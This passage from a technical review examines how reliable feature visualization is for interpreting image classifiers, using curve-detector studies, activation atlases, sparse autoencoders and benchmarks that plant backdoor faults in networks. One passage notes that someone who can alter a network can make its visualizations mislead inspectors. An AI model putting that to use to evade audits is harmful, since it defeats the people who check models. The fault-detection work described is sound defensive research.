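A similar debate surrounds the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning. In one version, every learning algorithm averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that this matters little in practice because almost all of those problems are patternless. The paper measures patterns by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. At most one in 512 random strings of bits can be shortened by ten bits or more, whereas real datasets compress well. Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns,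 even language models with random, untrained weights.

An observer could also assume that real units are simple and ignore complicated alternatives. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple. In the one-pixel example, f and g each consist of two straight lines, and g is f rotated by half a turn, so neither is simpler than the other. The simplest function with the same extremes is the straight line, which would be wrong by 0.47 at x = 0.5 for both units. An observer would need to know which simple functions training on photographs tends to produce. Geirhos and colleagues leave this question open because answering it would probably require solving some of the largest open questions in learning theory.

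Worst-case results sometimes hold for ordinary networks too. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that two popular attribution methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether increasing a feature raises the output. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets in the usual way, and both methods were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Three simpler methods were also close to random guessing on the image datasets. However, these tests concerned the effects of single pixels, so they are only indirect evidence about optimized images.

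The experiments on people are more direct, and they partly support the objection, because participants with optimized images scored well above chance. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because a person's way of reading the images may happen to suit the units in the experiment. They add that such a person would do worse than chance on other units. But the experimenters chose many of the units at random, so units that mislead people about very high and very low activations seem to be a minority in these networks. For less extreme photographs, accuracy with optimized images fell close to chance. This is consistent with the theory, since knowing a unit's extremes helps least in predicting the values in between.

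Geirhos and colleagues also tested their prediction that units closer to linear should be easier to understand. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started from each unit's top 20 photographs, ran 512 steps of optimization, and measured how much the gradient's direction changed from step to step. People had tended to understand a unit better when the direction changed less in the first few steps (a correlation of −0.36 between the change and their scores). The correlation was weaker over the whole path, and a second measure, the path's distance from a straight line, showed no relationship to their scores. Geirhos and colleagues call this evidence "very preliminary".

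If the relationship is real, developers could gain the missing knowledge by training a network to have nearly linear units or limited slopes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend research on this approach, but they did not build such a network.

### Models from other parties, and the authors' advice

Even if ordinary training produces well-behaved units, Geirhos and colleagues show that someone who can alter a network can make its visualizations misleading while barely changing its accuracy. Feature visualization therefore cannot certify a model supplied by another party. This matters because Nguyen and colleagues had proposed making it part of the standard testing of AI applications. Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether such deception will become a realistic threat, but they argue that a method's reliability shouldn't depend on the developer's good intentions.

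The theory also supports their advice to use feature visualization to form hypotheses about a unit but not to confirm them. Many units could have produced the same optimized image, and only measuring the units' responses to other images can tell them apart.

Geirhos and colleagues warn that feature visualization may fail even when combined, as they recommend, with dataset examples and other methods. The photographs that activate a unit most can also mislead, especially if someone has altered the network. Even in an unaltered network, a researcher with a perfect visualization of unit h and all eleven measurements would conclude that h was f.

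## Case studies that combine several methods

Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers to use optimized images to form hypotheses, then test them by other means. An unusually thorough example is the study of ten apparent curve detectors in mixed3b, an early module of InceptionV1. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiments, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) arranges them into seven arguments.

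The team chose curves partly to persuade sceptics. Most researchers accept that the first layers of a network contain edge detectors, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw, and mixed3b is close enough to the input that every connection can be traced back to the pixels.

"This unit detects curves" can mean several things, so Cammarata and colleagues split it into four claims:

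- **Causality:** the unit responds to the curve itself and not to something that usually accompanies curves.
- **Generality:** it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
- **Purity:** it has no second, unrelated trigger of any importance.
- **Family:** the ten units respond to the same shape at different angles and together cover all orientations.

The table pairs each of the seven arguments with the rival explanation it is best suited to rule out.

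| Evidence | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Optimized images | The unit responds to objects that happen to contain curves |
| Photographs from all activation levels | The unit behaves differently at ordinary activations than at its maximum |
| Drawn curves | Something else in the photographs causes the response |
| Rotated photographs | The ten units respond to ten unrelated things |
| Weights from earlier layers | The unit has a second trigger that no test image contained |
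| Connections to later layers | The network makes no use of the unit as a curve detector |
| A hand-written replacement | The account of how the unit works leaves out something essential |

### Optimized images and photographs

Whenever Cammarata and colleagues optimized an image for one of these units, they got curves, even with a diversity term that rewarded variety among the images. The curves usually had contrasting colours on their two sides. They also had short lines sticking out at right angles, like the teeth of a comb.

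*Zoom In* treats these images as proof of a causal link, because the optimization added everything in them to raise the activation. This slightly overstates the case, since the regularizer also affects what appears. But a penalty on high frequencies is unlikely to produce a curve by itself, and the diversity term could have revealed a second trigger of similar strength.

The photographs were needed to find out how unit 379 responds to images that don't activate it maximally. Cammarata and colleagues sampled images at random from every level of activation, including the negative values that the network later replaces with zero. The strongest activations came from curves that looked like the optimized image. Weak positive activations came from imperfect curves, such as those that were too flat or slightly rotated. Activations near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs,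 and the most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle.

Many of the top photographs showed clocks, so the team used attribution to check whether the unit responded to clocks. A unit's activation, before negative values become zero, is a weighted sum of activations in the layer below, so multiplying each earlier activation by its weight gives its contribution. In a photograph of a clock, for example, an early curve detector with an activation of 4 and a weight of 2 would contribute 8, while a detector for printed digits with an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.1 would contribute 0.5. To show what had mattered in a photograph, the team then optimized an image for all the contributions together. For the clocks, this image showed the curved rim.

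Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated the unit, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. The four groups separated clearly by activation. Some images he had labelled unrelated still activated the unit, and the attribution pictures showed faint curves in many of them. Cammarata and colleagues suggest that the unit was better than the human at finding curves in these images. The attribution pictures are weak evidence for this, because the unit's largest weights come from earlier curve and line detectors, so a picture built from its contributions will tend to contain curves anyway. Having a second person label the same images would have been a better check.

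Strong activations are very rare. Unit 379 is active in about 11% of cases, usually only slightly, and most of the images labelled as curves activate it weakly or not at all. This resembles the low hit rates that Gale and colleagues found for supposed object detectors. Cammarata and colleagues give no hit rate, because they think labelling errors would dominate it. They argue that a unit's effect on the rest of the network depends on the size of its activations as well as their frequency, so they weight each activation by its size. For example, if 2 images in 1,000 activate a unit at 500 and another 100 activate it at 10, each group contributes a total of 1,000.

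By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of unit 379's activation. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. They may be right, but 45% is a large share to attribute to error, and the photographs alone would not rule out a second function made up of many weak responses.

### Drawn curves and rotation

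To test the units without clocks, wheels or other objects in the image, Cammarata and colleagues drew curves of many orientations and radii and measured each unit's response. The best drawings activated a unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average for the dataset. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The units responded to a wide range of radii but a narrower range of orientations.

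This tolerance suggested another hypothesis, that the units respond to any shape with an edge at the right angle. The team tested it by drawing two straight lines that meet in a corner. A unit responded when either line matched the direction of part of its preferred curve, and more strongly when both did. The response grew further as the team gradually rounded off the corner. The unit therefore responds a little to the parts of a curve and most to the whole curve, a more precise description than the optimized image or the photographs had given.

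In the drawings, changes in angle or curvature that a person can barely see sometimes moved a unit's activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues call the units fragile and expect that changes to individual pixels could affect the activation even more. Even a well-supported description of a unit can therefore fail on particular images, as one would expect from the theory about functions with steep slopes.

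To test whether the ten units belong together, the team gradually rotated photographs that activate one of them. As one unit's activation fell, the activation of the unit for the next orientation rose. *Zoom In* says that together the units cover the full circle of orientations, but the plots in *Curve Detectors* show two large gaps near the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Units that respond to curves in two different orientations fill some of these gaps, though later work with sparse autoencoders revised this explanation.

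### Reading and rewriting the weights

All these tests use a finite number of images, so they leave the same kind of gaps as the eleven measurements of unit h. The weights can help fill these gaps because they determine the response to every possible image.

A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector in mixed3a to a full one in mixed3b. When both respond to the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve. The later unit therefore detects a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, so they suppress the later unit's response. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the later unit's orientation.

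*Zoom In* reports no sign of a second trigger in these weights, but it acknowledges many small weights whose role is unclear. The grid is also a simplification. This part of the network first uses 1 by 1 filters to reduce the number of channels, then sets negative values to zero before applying the 5 by 5 filters. The team multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the zeroing step. The same simplification affects the attribution pictures, which treat the unit as an exact weighted sum of mixed3a. Only someone who already knows what the units in mixed3a respond to can interpret the weights, so each layer's explanation depends on the one before it.

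In the next layer, the units that receive strong input from curve detectors include detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, as expected if the network uses the curve detectors to detect curves. These connections are less direct evidence than ablation, which would measure how much the later units depend on the curve detectors.

For their last argument in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a new network by hand, following their account of how lines and small curves combine into larger ones. They compared its units with the original ones on drawn curves and found that the two respond similarly across a range of radii and orientations. Because the new network has around 50,000 parameters, a wrong account is unlikely to have worked by luck. However, the hand-written network is less tolerant of changes in colour and texture than the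 original, so the account explains the basic response to a curve better than it explains the generality that makes the units useful on photographs.

### What the optimized images contributed

The optimized images quickly suggested the hypothesis. Cammarata and colleagues say they understood the basics of these units at first glance, from optimized images and photographs together. The optimized images also gave early evidence that no other kind of input activated the units as strongly.

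Feature visualization's most distinctive contribution was the comb pattern, a set of lines at right angles to the curve, which Cammarata and colleagues say is easiest to see in optimized images. In a photograph of a clock or a wheel, such marks and spokes look like part of the object, so there would be no reason to think the unit responds to them. The team offers several explanations, including that the lines are a side effect of how the network builds a curve detector, but does not settle on one. They also mention that a similar shape, a circle with lines pointing outwards, was among the strongest stimuli for a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex.

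The main conclusion, that these units detect curves, rests more on the other methods than on the optimized images. The drawings showed how the response depends on angle and radius, and the weights showed how the network computes it. The optimized images were not needed to prevent a mistake about the clocks in the photographs, since attribution and the drawings would have been enough. This case supports using optimized images to start an investigation more than it supports the idea that they are needed to separate causes from correlations.

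Curves are a feature a person might think of without looking inside a network. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes a less obvious group, fifteen units in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. According to *Zoom In*, they probably help find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. Nobody had predicted these units, so looking at them did more than confirm what the researchers already believed.

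Test images are harder to draw for units in later layers, so *Zoom In* proposes using a three-dimensional model of a dog to generate them for a unit that seems to detect dogs' heads from any angle. It also traces how the network builds such a unit. One group of units detects heads facing left and another detects heads facing right. Each group suppresses the other, and a later unit responds to either direction. An optimized image for the later unit could show both kinds of head, but only the connections show that the network first processes them separately.

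### An interface that joins visualization and attribution

Studying a unit in this way takes a long time, and explaining why a network classified a photograph as a Labrador may require considering hundreds of units. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) presents interfaces for this purpose, which use each unit's optimized image as its icon. For a given photograph, the program lists the most active units by icon instead of by number, so a user might see floppy ears, a snout and fur.

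The icons show what the network detected but not how it affected the classification. For that, the program estimates each unit's contribution to a class score y as

contribution of unit k = aₖ · ∂y/∂aₖ

where aₖ is the unit's activation and ∂y/∂aₖ is the rate at which the score rises with it. If the floppy-ear unit has an activation of 3 and the score for "Labrador retriever" rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation, the estimated contribution is 1.5. A second unit with an activation of 10 and a rate of 0.01 contributes only 0.1, although it comes first in a list sorted by activation. Users can also point to a unit to see where in the photograph it is active and which earlier units contributed to it.

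A third method reduces the number of things to look at. The activations of mixed4a for one photograph form a table with 196 rows, one for each position, and 512 columns, one for each channel. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones:

A ≈ S · C

With six groups, S has 196 rows and 6 columns and shows where each group is active. C has 6 rows and 512 columns and shows which channels belong to each group. Neither table may contain negative numbers, and this restriction tends to produce interpretable groups. The program then creates an optimized image for each group, so a user sees six pictures and six maps instead of 100,352 numbers. The program has to compute new groups for each photograph.

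Here the optimized image serves as a label, which makes mistakes harder to notice. If a unit responds to both cat faces and cars but its icon shows only a cat's face, a user looking at a photograph of a car will read that the network detected a cat. To address this, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* suggests showing several varied images for each unit, or replacing single units with directions that have clearer meanings. It also notes that attribution can be unreliable, especially between distant layers, where the effect of one unit depends on other units. Between neighbouring layers the relationship is close to linear, so the estimates should be better.

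Olah and colleagues used optimized images for the icons to avoid misleading correlations, but they note that other methods would work too. Photographs could replace the optimized images without any other change to the interface. They call the interfaces speculative, and they chose InceptionV1 for the demonstration because its units seem unusually meaningful. Their work is good evidence that the methods can be combined in one tool, but it would take an experiment to find out whether users of the tool reach correct conclusions.

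### A prediction from an activation atlas

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, extended the approach from one photograph to a million. Their program works as follows:

1. It runs a million ImageNet training images through InceptionV1 and records the activations of one layer at one random position in each image. In a middle layer, this gives a list of around 512 numbers per image.
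2. A method such as UMAP places each list as a point on a flat map, with similar lists close together.
3. The program divides the map into a grid and averages the lists in each cell.
4. It optimizes an image for each average, with an objective much like the one that Hamblin and colleagues later used for pairs of units.
5. It estimates which classes each average supports, using the attribution method above.

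The result is a large picture in which animal heads shade into fur, then legs, then ground, beaches and water. Unlike a catalogue of single units, it shows combinations of activations that photographs produce. But averaging can hide differences within a cell. If half the points in a cell have the activations (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which none of the photographs produced. Carter and colleagues warn that the size of the cells and the settings of the mapping method can change the picture considerably, and that an atlas shows only what is in the images used to make it.

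Carter and colleagues used the atlas to predict some of the network's mistakes. To compare two classes, they arranged the cells by how much more they supported one than the other. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one cell on the shark side looked like a shark's teeth and pink mouth, but also like the red stitching on a baseball. The class it supported most was "baseball". They predicted that adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale would push the classification towards "great white shark". When they pasted in a small baseball, the top classification changed to "great white shark". With a larger ball, it became "baseball".

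Other pairs of classes produced similar cases. An icon that supported "scuba diver" over "snorkel" looked like a round piece of metal, and its strongest class was "steam locomotive", presumably because air tanks resemble parts of a locomotive. Noodles seemed to distinguish "wok" from "frying pan", but pasting noodles next to a frying pan had a weaker effect.

Carter and colleagues tested ten such patches on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The patches changed the classification to the intended class for about two in five images, and for about half when the program used the best corner and size for each image. The team also compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check that the patches did not work merely by covering part of the original object.

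Few studies of optimized images include a test like this. The images suggested something surprising about the network's behaviour, and pasting pictures of ordinary objects into photographs confirmed it often enough to rule out a lucky example. Random noise is an easy comparison, though. Pictures of objects that the atlas had not singled out would have been a harder one, since any recognizable object might disturb the classification somewhat. The experiment also doesn't show that the stitching was responsible, which the researchers could have tested by pasting in a plain white ball.

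Carter and colleagues say that not all pairs of classes reveal such patches, that many icons would have no effect, and that a systematic search by other means would probably find better ones. Adversarial patches, which are optimized directly to fool a network, are much more reliable. But a person usually can't tell from an adversarial patch why it works, whereas here people understood enough to choose an ordinary object in advance.

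### From units to directions

Both interfaces could work with directions instead of units, and *Zoom In* gives a reason they might need to. In mixed4c, one unit detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads this information over several units that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping a separate car unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. Because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, later layers can still tell them apart, and the network can represent more features than it has units. A person who examines these units one at a time will see that they respond mainly to dogs and sometimes to cars, but not why.

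A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such features. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method to five early layers of the network, including mixed3b. The autoencoder rewrites each list of activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction, and fᵢ(x) is how active that direction is. Training reduces two things at once, the error of this approximation and a penalty on the total of the activities fᵢ. The penalty is meant to leave only a few directions active for any one image. Gorton allowed between two and eight times as many directions as there were units, and trained on five billion activations, choosing positions with large activations more often because most positions contain little of interest.

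Gorton interpreted the directions using optimized images made with the 2017 method and photographs sampled from ten equal intervals between zero and the highest activation. The intervals were meant to guard against the kind of illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues had described. In the layer conv2d1, one direction responded to a gradual change in brightness. The unit that contributed most to it had been hard to classify in earlier work, and the autoencoder split that unit's activity into brightness changes at several angles, colour contrasts and more complex patterns. In mixed3b, the autoencoder split a unit for boundaries with fur on one side into a direction for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur.

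Gorton then repeated the test with drawn curves. Some directions closely matched the known curve detectors, while others responded to curves at angles between those the known detectors covered. The months of work on ten units had missed these members of the family because no single unit represented them. All seven arguments could be correct about each unit and still not fully explain how the network detects curves.

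The units that respond to curves at two angles provided another test. The autoencoder split one of them mainly into three directions, one for each angle and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the last direction was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. As the penalty increased, the highest activation of the direction that responded to both angles fell, while those of the two single-angle directions rose. This fits the idea that the unit mixes two separate features. But the penalty favours some ways of dividing the activations over others, so the trend doesn't establish that later layers treat the two curves separately. Suppressing one direction and measuring the effect on later units could test this.

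Gorton describes the study as a very early report and says its examples seem representative, but does not try to show this systematically. Gorton also warns that a widely used copy of InceptionV1 for newer software differed slightly from the original in one type of layer, which changed the network's behaviour significantly. Gorton corrected the copy first, because otherwise the new directions would have come from a different network than the one in which the curve detectors had been found.

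### Changing the network to test a direction

*SALVE* trains a sparse autoencoder on the last layer before classification in a ResNet-18 that distinguishes ten kinds of objects. It interprets the resulting directions with optimized images, top photographs and heat maps, then edits the network's weights to see what each direction does, a step that Gorton's study lacks. For one direction, the optimization began with noise, produced round shapes, and ended with the dimpled texture of golf balls.

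The edit scales each weight of the final layer according to how strongly the chosen direction involves the corresponding unit:

w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ · max(0, 1 ± α·|cⱼ|)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit j to class i, cⱼ is unit j's share in the direction, and α is the strength of the edit. A minus sign weakens the direction and a plus sign strengthens it. With α = 2, weakening the direction reduces the weight from a unit with cⱼ = 0.3 to 40% of its original value and leaves the weight from a unit with cⱼ = 0 unchanged.

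Weakening the main direction for "church" reduced the accuracy for churches almost to zero and had little effect on the other classes. In a photograph containing both a church and a golf ball, the same edit changed the classification from church to golf ball. These results show that the direction matters for the class, but they are not very surprising. The layer is the last one before the class scores, and *SALVE* selected the direction because it was most active for churches, so the direction may be little more than the network's own label for the class. Two other editing methods, one of which doesn't use the autoencoder, achieved about the same results.

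A direction shared by two classes, churches and petrol pumps, is more informative. Its top photographs showed examples of both with tower-like shapes. Weakening the direction reduced accuracy for petrol pumps but hardly changed it for churches, and strengthening it raised accuracy for petrol pumps. Someone who saw only the photographs would probably have guessed that towers matter more for churches. *SALVE* suggests that the network can do without the tower because it also recognizes churches by other features, such as stained glass. Testing that explanation would take another experiment, such as weakening several of these features together. The edit also slightly raised accuracy for chain saws, which nobody would have expected from the images.

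*SALVE* measures how much a class depends on a direction by the smallest α that reduces the class score to zero, leaving out the constant that the network adds to each score. For weak edits, this is approximately

α_crit ≈ z / R, with z = Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ and R = Σ |cⱼ|·wᵢⱼxⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation of unit j. Suppose one unit adds 6 to the score and has a share of 0.5 in the direction, while another subtracts 3 and has no share in it. Then z is 3, R is also 3, and α_crit is 1. At that strength the first unit's contribution is halved to 3, which exactly cancels the second. A class that relies heavily on one direction has a low threshold. When several units support a class and the direction involves some much more than others, the approximation gives too low a value, so *SALVE* also computes the threshold numerically.

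As with ablation, a successful edit shows which classes depend on a direction but doesn't confirm that the direction means what the optimized image suggests. Testing that would require using the optimized image of a golf ball to predict how the edit affects particular photographs. For example, the prediction might be that the edit will impair recognition of golf balls more when their dimples are visible than when they are out of focus.

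### Selected cases and the cost of a careful one

Kriegeskorte's objection that hand-picked units may be exceptions applies to these case studies too. The curve detectors are in an early layer, and they are simple and easy to draw. Carter and colleagues say they picked some of their comparisons by hand for brevity, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses a network whose units seem easier to understand than those of most other networks.

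What would have counted as evidence against the hypothesis can also be unclear. The study of unit 379 explains weak responses to edges as a natural part of curve detection, and many responses to images without visible curves as responses to curves that the human had missed. Each explanation is plausible, but with enough such explanations, almost any unit could be called a curve detector.

*Zoom In* argues that claims about small parts of a network are easier to falsify than claims about the whole. Someone who understands a group of connected units should be able to predict the effect of changing the weights, and if the group is small enough, claims about it can be checked mathematically. Some of the work on curve detectors meets this standard, since the drawn corners could have activated the units as strongly as curves did, and the hand-written network could have failed. Olah and colleagues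 also compare their work to early microscopy, which began with drawings of what people saw and still became a science. The comparison explains why descriptive work can be worth doing, but it isn't evidence that a particular description is correct.

The reply also covers only the units that someone has studied. *Zoom In* claims that understandable features are typical, based on thousands of hours of looking at units, which other people can't easily check. It says its evidence that the same features appear in different networks is anecdotal. A random sample of units, with the tests and failure criteria fixed in advance, would answer the objection better than another successful case.

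Such a sample would take a lot of work. Cammarata and colleagues expected to need a week for the curve detectors but spent months, and they say that a complete investigation would fill a book. If every group of ten units took two months, the 5,488 output channels of InceptionV1's modules would take one team about 91 years. Some of that work would not have to be repeated, because the tools now exist and related units can share an explanation. But later units are harder to test with drawings, and the features that Gorton found do not correspond to single units.

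## Tests on networks with known faults

Researchers have no reference against which to check their description of the curve detectors, even after months of work. They can avoid this problem by planting a fault in a network. They then know which feature causes the fault, so they can count how often a method reveals it.

### Planting the faults

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve faults in a ResNet50. Each one links a trigger to a wrong class. The team altered a small share of the ImageNet training images and trained the network on them for two more passes through the data. There were four faults of each kind:

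- **Patches:** a small picture pasted onto a photograph changes the classification. A smiley emoji, for example, produces the answer "bullfrog".
- **Styles:** the whole photograph takes on a texture, such as elephant skin, through style transfer.
- **Objects:** the trigger is something already in the photograph. Here the team changed only the labels, so that the network learned to classify photographs containing a fork as "cicada".

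Each patch or style appeared in about one in 3,000 training images, and each object led to a new label on about one in 1,500. Half of the patches and styles were designed to affect only one class each. For example, a green star made the network label wallets as orangutans but was meant to have no effect on images of other things.

On validation images, the patches produced the intended wrong answer 92% to 98% of the time, the styles 82% to 100%, and the objects only 31% to 43%. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points, but this drop doesn't show that forks or emojis trigger wrong answers.

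### Nine methods and a multiple-choice test

Four of the nine methods were versions of feature visualization. Two maximized the score of the wrong class, such as "cicada", and two maximized the activations of ten units in the layer just before the class scores. In each pair, one method stored the image in the Fourier basis of the 2017 recipe and the other stored it as a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position.

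The other five methods look for something that changes the network's classification of photographs when added to them. TABOR and adversarial patches optimize the added pixels directly. Two methods, both called robust feature-level adversaries, use an image generator. One adjusts the generator's internal activations, and the other retrains it. SNAFUE starts from patches made with a generator, then searches a collection of real images for those that produce the most similar activations in the network.

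A separate group of 100 participants judged each method. For each fault, they saw ten of the method's images and chose which of eight options the images resembled. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with averages for each kind of fault calculated from the published scores.

| Images shown | Patches | Styles | Objects | All twelve |
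|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Ten units, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Class score, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Ten units, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Class score, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patches | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Generator, adjusted | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Generator, retrained | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

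With the 2017 basis, people did no better than guessing. This is a serious failure for a method that researchers use to find out what networks have learned, but not every kind of optimized image failed. When the computer maximized the same class scores with a CPPN, people averaged 37%, and 97% of them identified the smiley emoji. The team also used off-the-shelf feature visualization code but tuned TABOR for these faults. Some runs for the ten units produced only grey images. Zimmermann and colleagues had found that the 2017 settings did not transfer to other networks, so better settings might have raised the score.

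Visualizing the ten units was no better than visualizing the class score, and with a CPPN it was clearly worse. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network represents a trigger as a pattern across many units, and that some of the ten units have little to do with the trigger. The way they chose the units may also have hurt the results. They doubled each unit's activation on validation images and kept the units that raised the class score most. A unit that responds only to the emoji has zero activation on images without one, so doubling it changes nothing and this procedure would miss the unit they were looking for.

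A score above 12.5%, the rate expected from guessing, does not always mean that a method succeeded. TABOR's images look essentially like noise, yet 45% of people picked the right answer for the jellybean style. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise just looked more like jellybeans than like the other seven options. Images can also consistently mislead people. With the retrained generator, only 1% recognized the fork, although 86% to 100% recognized the other three objects.

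The team also gave the test to CLIP, the model trained on pictures and captions, to see whether a program could replace the participants. Its average confidence in the correct answer was between 6% and 21%, depending on the method, so people were still better at the test. Attribution methods also did poorly on photographs that already contained a planted patch. Only one of the 16 tested consistently located the patch better than a simple edge detector.

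### Whether several methods together found more

People who saw the images from all nine methods were right 49% of the time, compared with 47% for the best single method, a difference that was not statistically significant. For each of the twelve faults, at least one single method scored higher than the combination. Someone who always knew which method to trust for each fault would have reached about 72%, although picking the best of nine scores after the fact exaggerates this somewhat.

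However, the combination was much more reliable than its average suggests. Apart from the styles, which hardly anyone recognized, there were eight faults, and each individual method scored 10% or less on at least one of them. The combination's lowest score on these eight was 35%. It reached 88% on the fork, for example, where the retrained generator had almost completely failed. Someone investigating an unknown fault can't tell in advance which method will fail, so this reliability is valuable even without a higher average. Casper and colleagues attribute it to the methods' different priors, and recommend a toolbox over a search for one best method.

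This supports combining different kinds of optimized images, but the benchmark has no condition with dataset examples. Casper and colleagues argue that searching a dataset can't reveal a trigger that the dataset lacks. That is true of the emoji patch, but forks appear in ImageNet photographs. If about one in 1,500 of the 50,000 validation images contains a fork, there are about 33 such images. With a success rate of 31%, the network would label about ten of them "cicada". A researcher could find them by looking through all the photographs that the network labels "cicada" for ones that don't show the insect. This check might have revealed several of the object faults, and it would have been a useful baseline.

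### The 2024 competition

The same benchmark became a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes its two tasks. In the first, entrants submitted images or captions for the twelve known faults, and 100 new participants used them to take the multiple-choice test. Entrants had to beat the combination's score of 49%.

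Yun and colleagues won and set a new record. They retrained a generator to produce patches that cause the wrong answer, while discouraging patches that look like the wrong class itself. They also compared the faulty network with an ordinary one, to see which classes only the faulty network confused. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the organisers' results page, lists the remaining entries in this order:

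- **FEUD**, by Moore and colleagues, optimizes a patch, has a model describe it in words, and redraws it with a diffusion model guided by the description.
- **TextCAVs**, by Nicolson, produces words instead of images. It translates the CLIP representation of a word such as "spoon" into a direction in the network's activations, then measures how much the class score rises along that direction. Words that matter to the faulty network but not to an ordinary one are suspects.
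- **Prototype Generation**, by Tagade and Rumbelow, is the closest to plain feature visualization. It optimizes the pixels directly with weak penalties, small random transformations and a term that rewards variety.

Tagade and Rumbelow found that images made by maximizing the class score tended to show features the network had learned from real photographs of the class, which hid the trigger. An image that maximizes the score for "cicada" can show only a cicada, just as the image for the invented unit showed fur and no cars. Tagade and Rumbelow changed the objective, but the problem still appeared in their results.

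The second task was harder because it had no answer options. The organisers had planted four more object faults and kept the triggers secret. Entrants knew which wrong class each fault produced and could submit one guess per fault, using any method.

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | found | found | found | found |
| TextCAVs | found | found | found | found |
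| FEUD | found | "basket" | found | found |
| Prototype Generation | found | found | found | "Christmas tree" |
| SNAFUE, used by Nguyen | found | "barrel" | "white dog" | "boxing gloves" |

Prototype Generation ranked last with the crowd, but its developers used it to find three of the four secret triggers. Optimized images can therefore help an experienced person find a fault without a list of options, at least when that person knows which class to investigate. Two entries found all four triggers, but one of them created no images. Both used an ordinary network for comparison, which makes a planted fault much easier to isolate.

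Style faults remained unsolved. According to Casper and colleagues, they may be too hard for current methods, or people may be unable to recognize them from images. The captions that Moore and Shriver published with their code show one way a method can fail. The caption for the clownfish patch mentions a clown fish in the water, but the one for the jaguar style describes a dog standing in the grass. The jaguar fault made the network wrongly predict a breed of dog, so the method had probably recovered that class instead of the trigger.

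Most later research on planted faults has not tested whether people can name the trigger. *DISTIL* (2025) uses a diffusion model to reconstruct triggers in image classifiers, but its main score measures how accurately the reconstructions separate faulty networks from clean ones. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) lists earlier contests on detecting and removing such faults in image classifiers, but its own contest uses networks that forecast time series. No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the human test on a vision model.

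### Faults that nobody planted

Ordinary training produces faults too. For example, one network classified a grey whale with a baseball as a great white shark. Researchers can confirm a suspected fault of this kind by changing the image and measuring the result. But they have no complete list of these faults, so they can't count the ones they missed.

Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE to search an unaltered ResNet-18. They paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most often confused it with. For each pair, they looked for ten real images that would make the network mistake the first class for the second when pasted into a photograph. Of the 50,000 images, 6.9% caused the mistake in at least half of the photographs tested, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from photographs of the second class. Some of the faults are easy to describe. For example, adding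 a cat made the network classify envelopes as cartons, and adding a young child made it classify a bicycle built for two as a tricycle.

The method mostly failed between unrelated classes. The team tried to turn ten kinds of clothing into ten kinds of traffic objects, and only one image in 1,000 worked at least half the time. Even when an image worked, the reason was sometimes unclear. The images that turned one breed of dog into another contained different mixes of brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and nobody could tell by looking which of these mattered.

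### Salient ImageNet

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) searched for features that help a network recognize a class but are not part of the object, such as the water around a duck. They call these spurious features, and they call the parts of the object core features. Their study is one of the largest to show people dataset examples, attribution maps and optimized images together.

They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, because the units of such networks tend to be easier to interpret. For each of 232 classes, they chose the five units that contributed most to the class from the last layer before the class scores. They measured contribution as average activation times weight. This gave 1,160 class-unit pairs.

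For each pair, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw three kinds of image:

- the five photographs assigned to the class that activated the unit most
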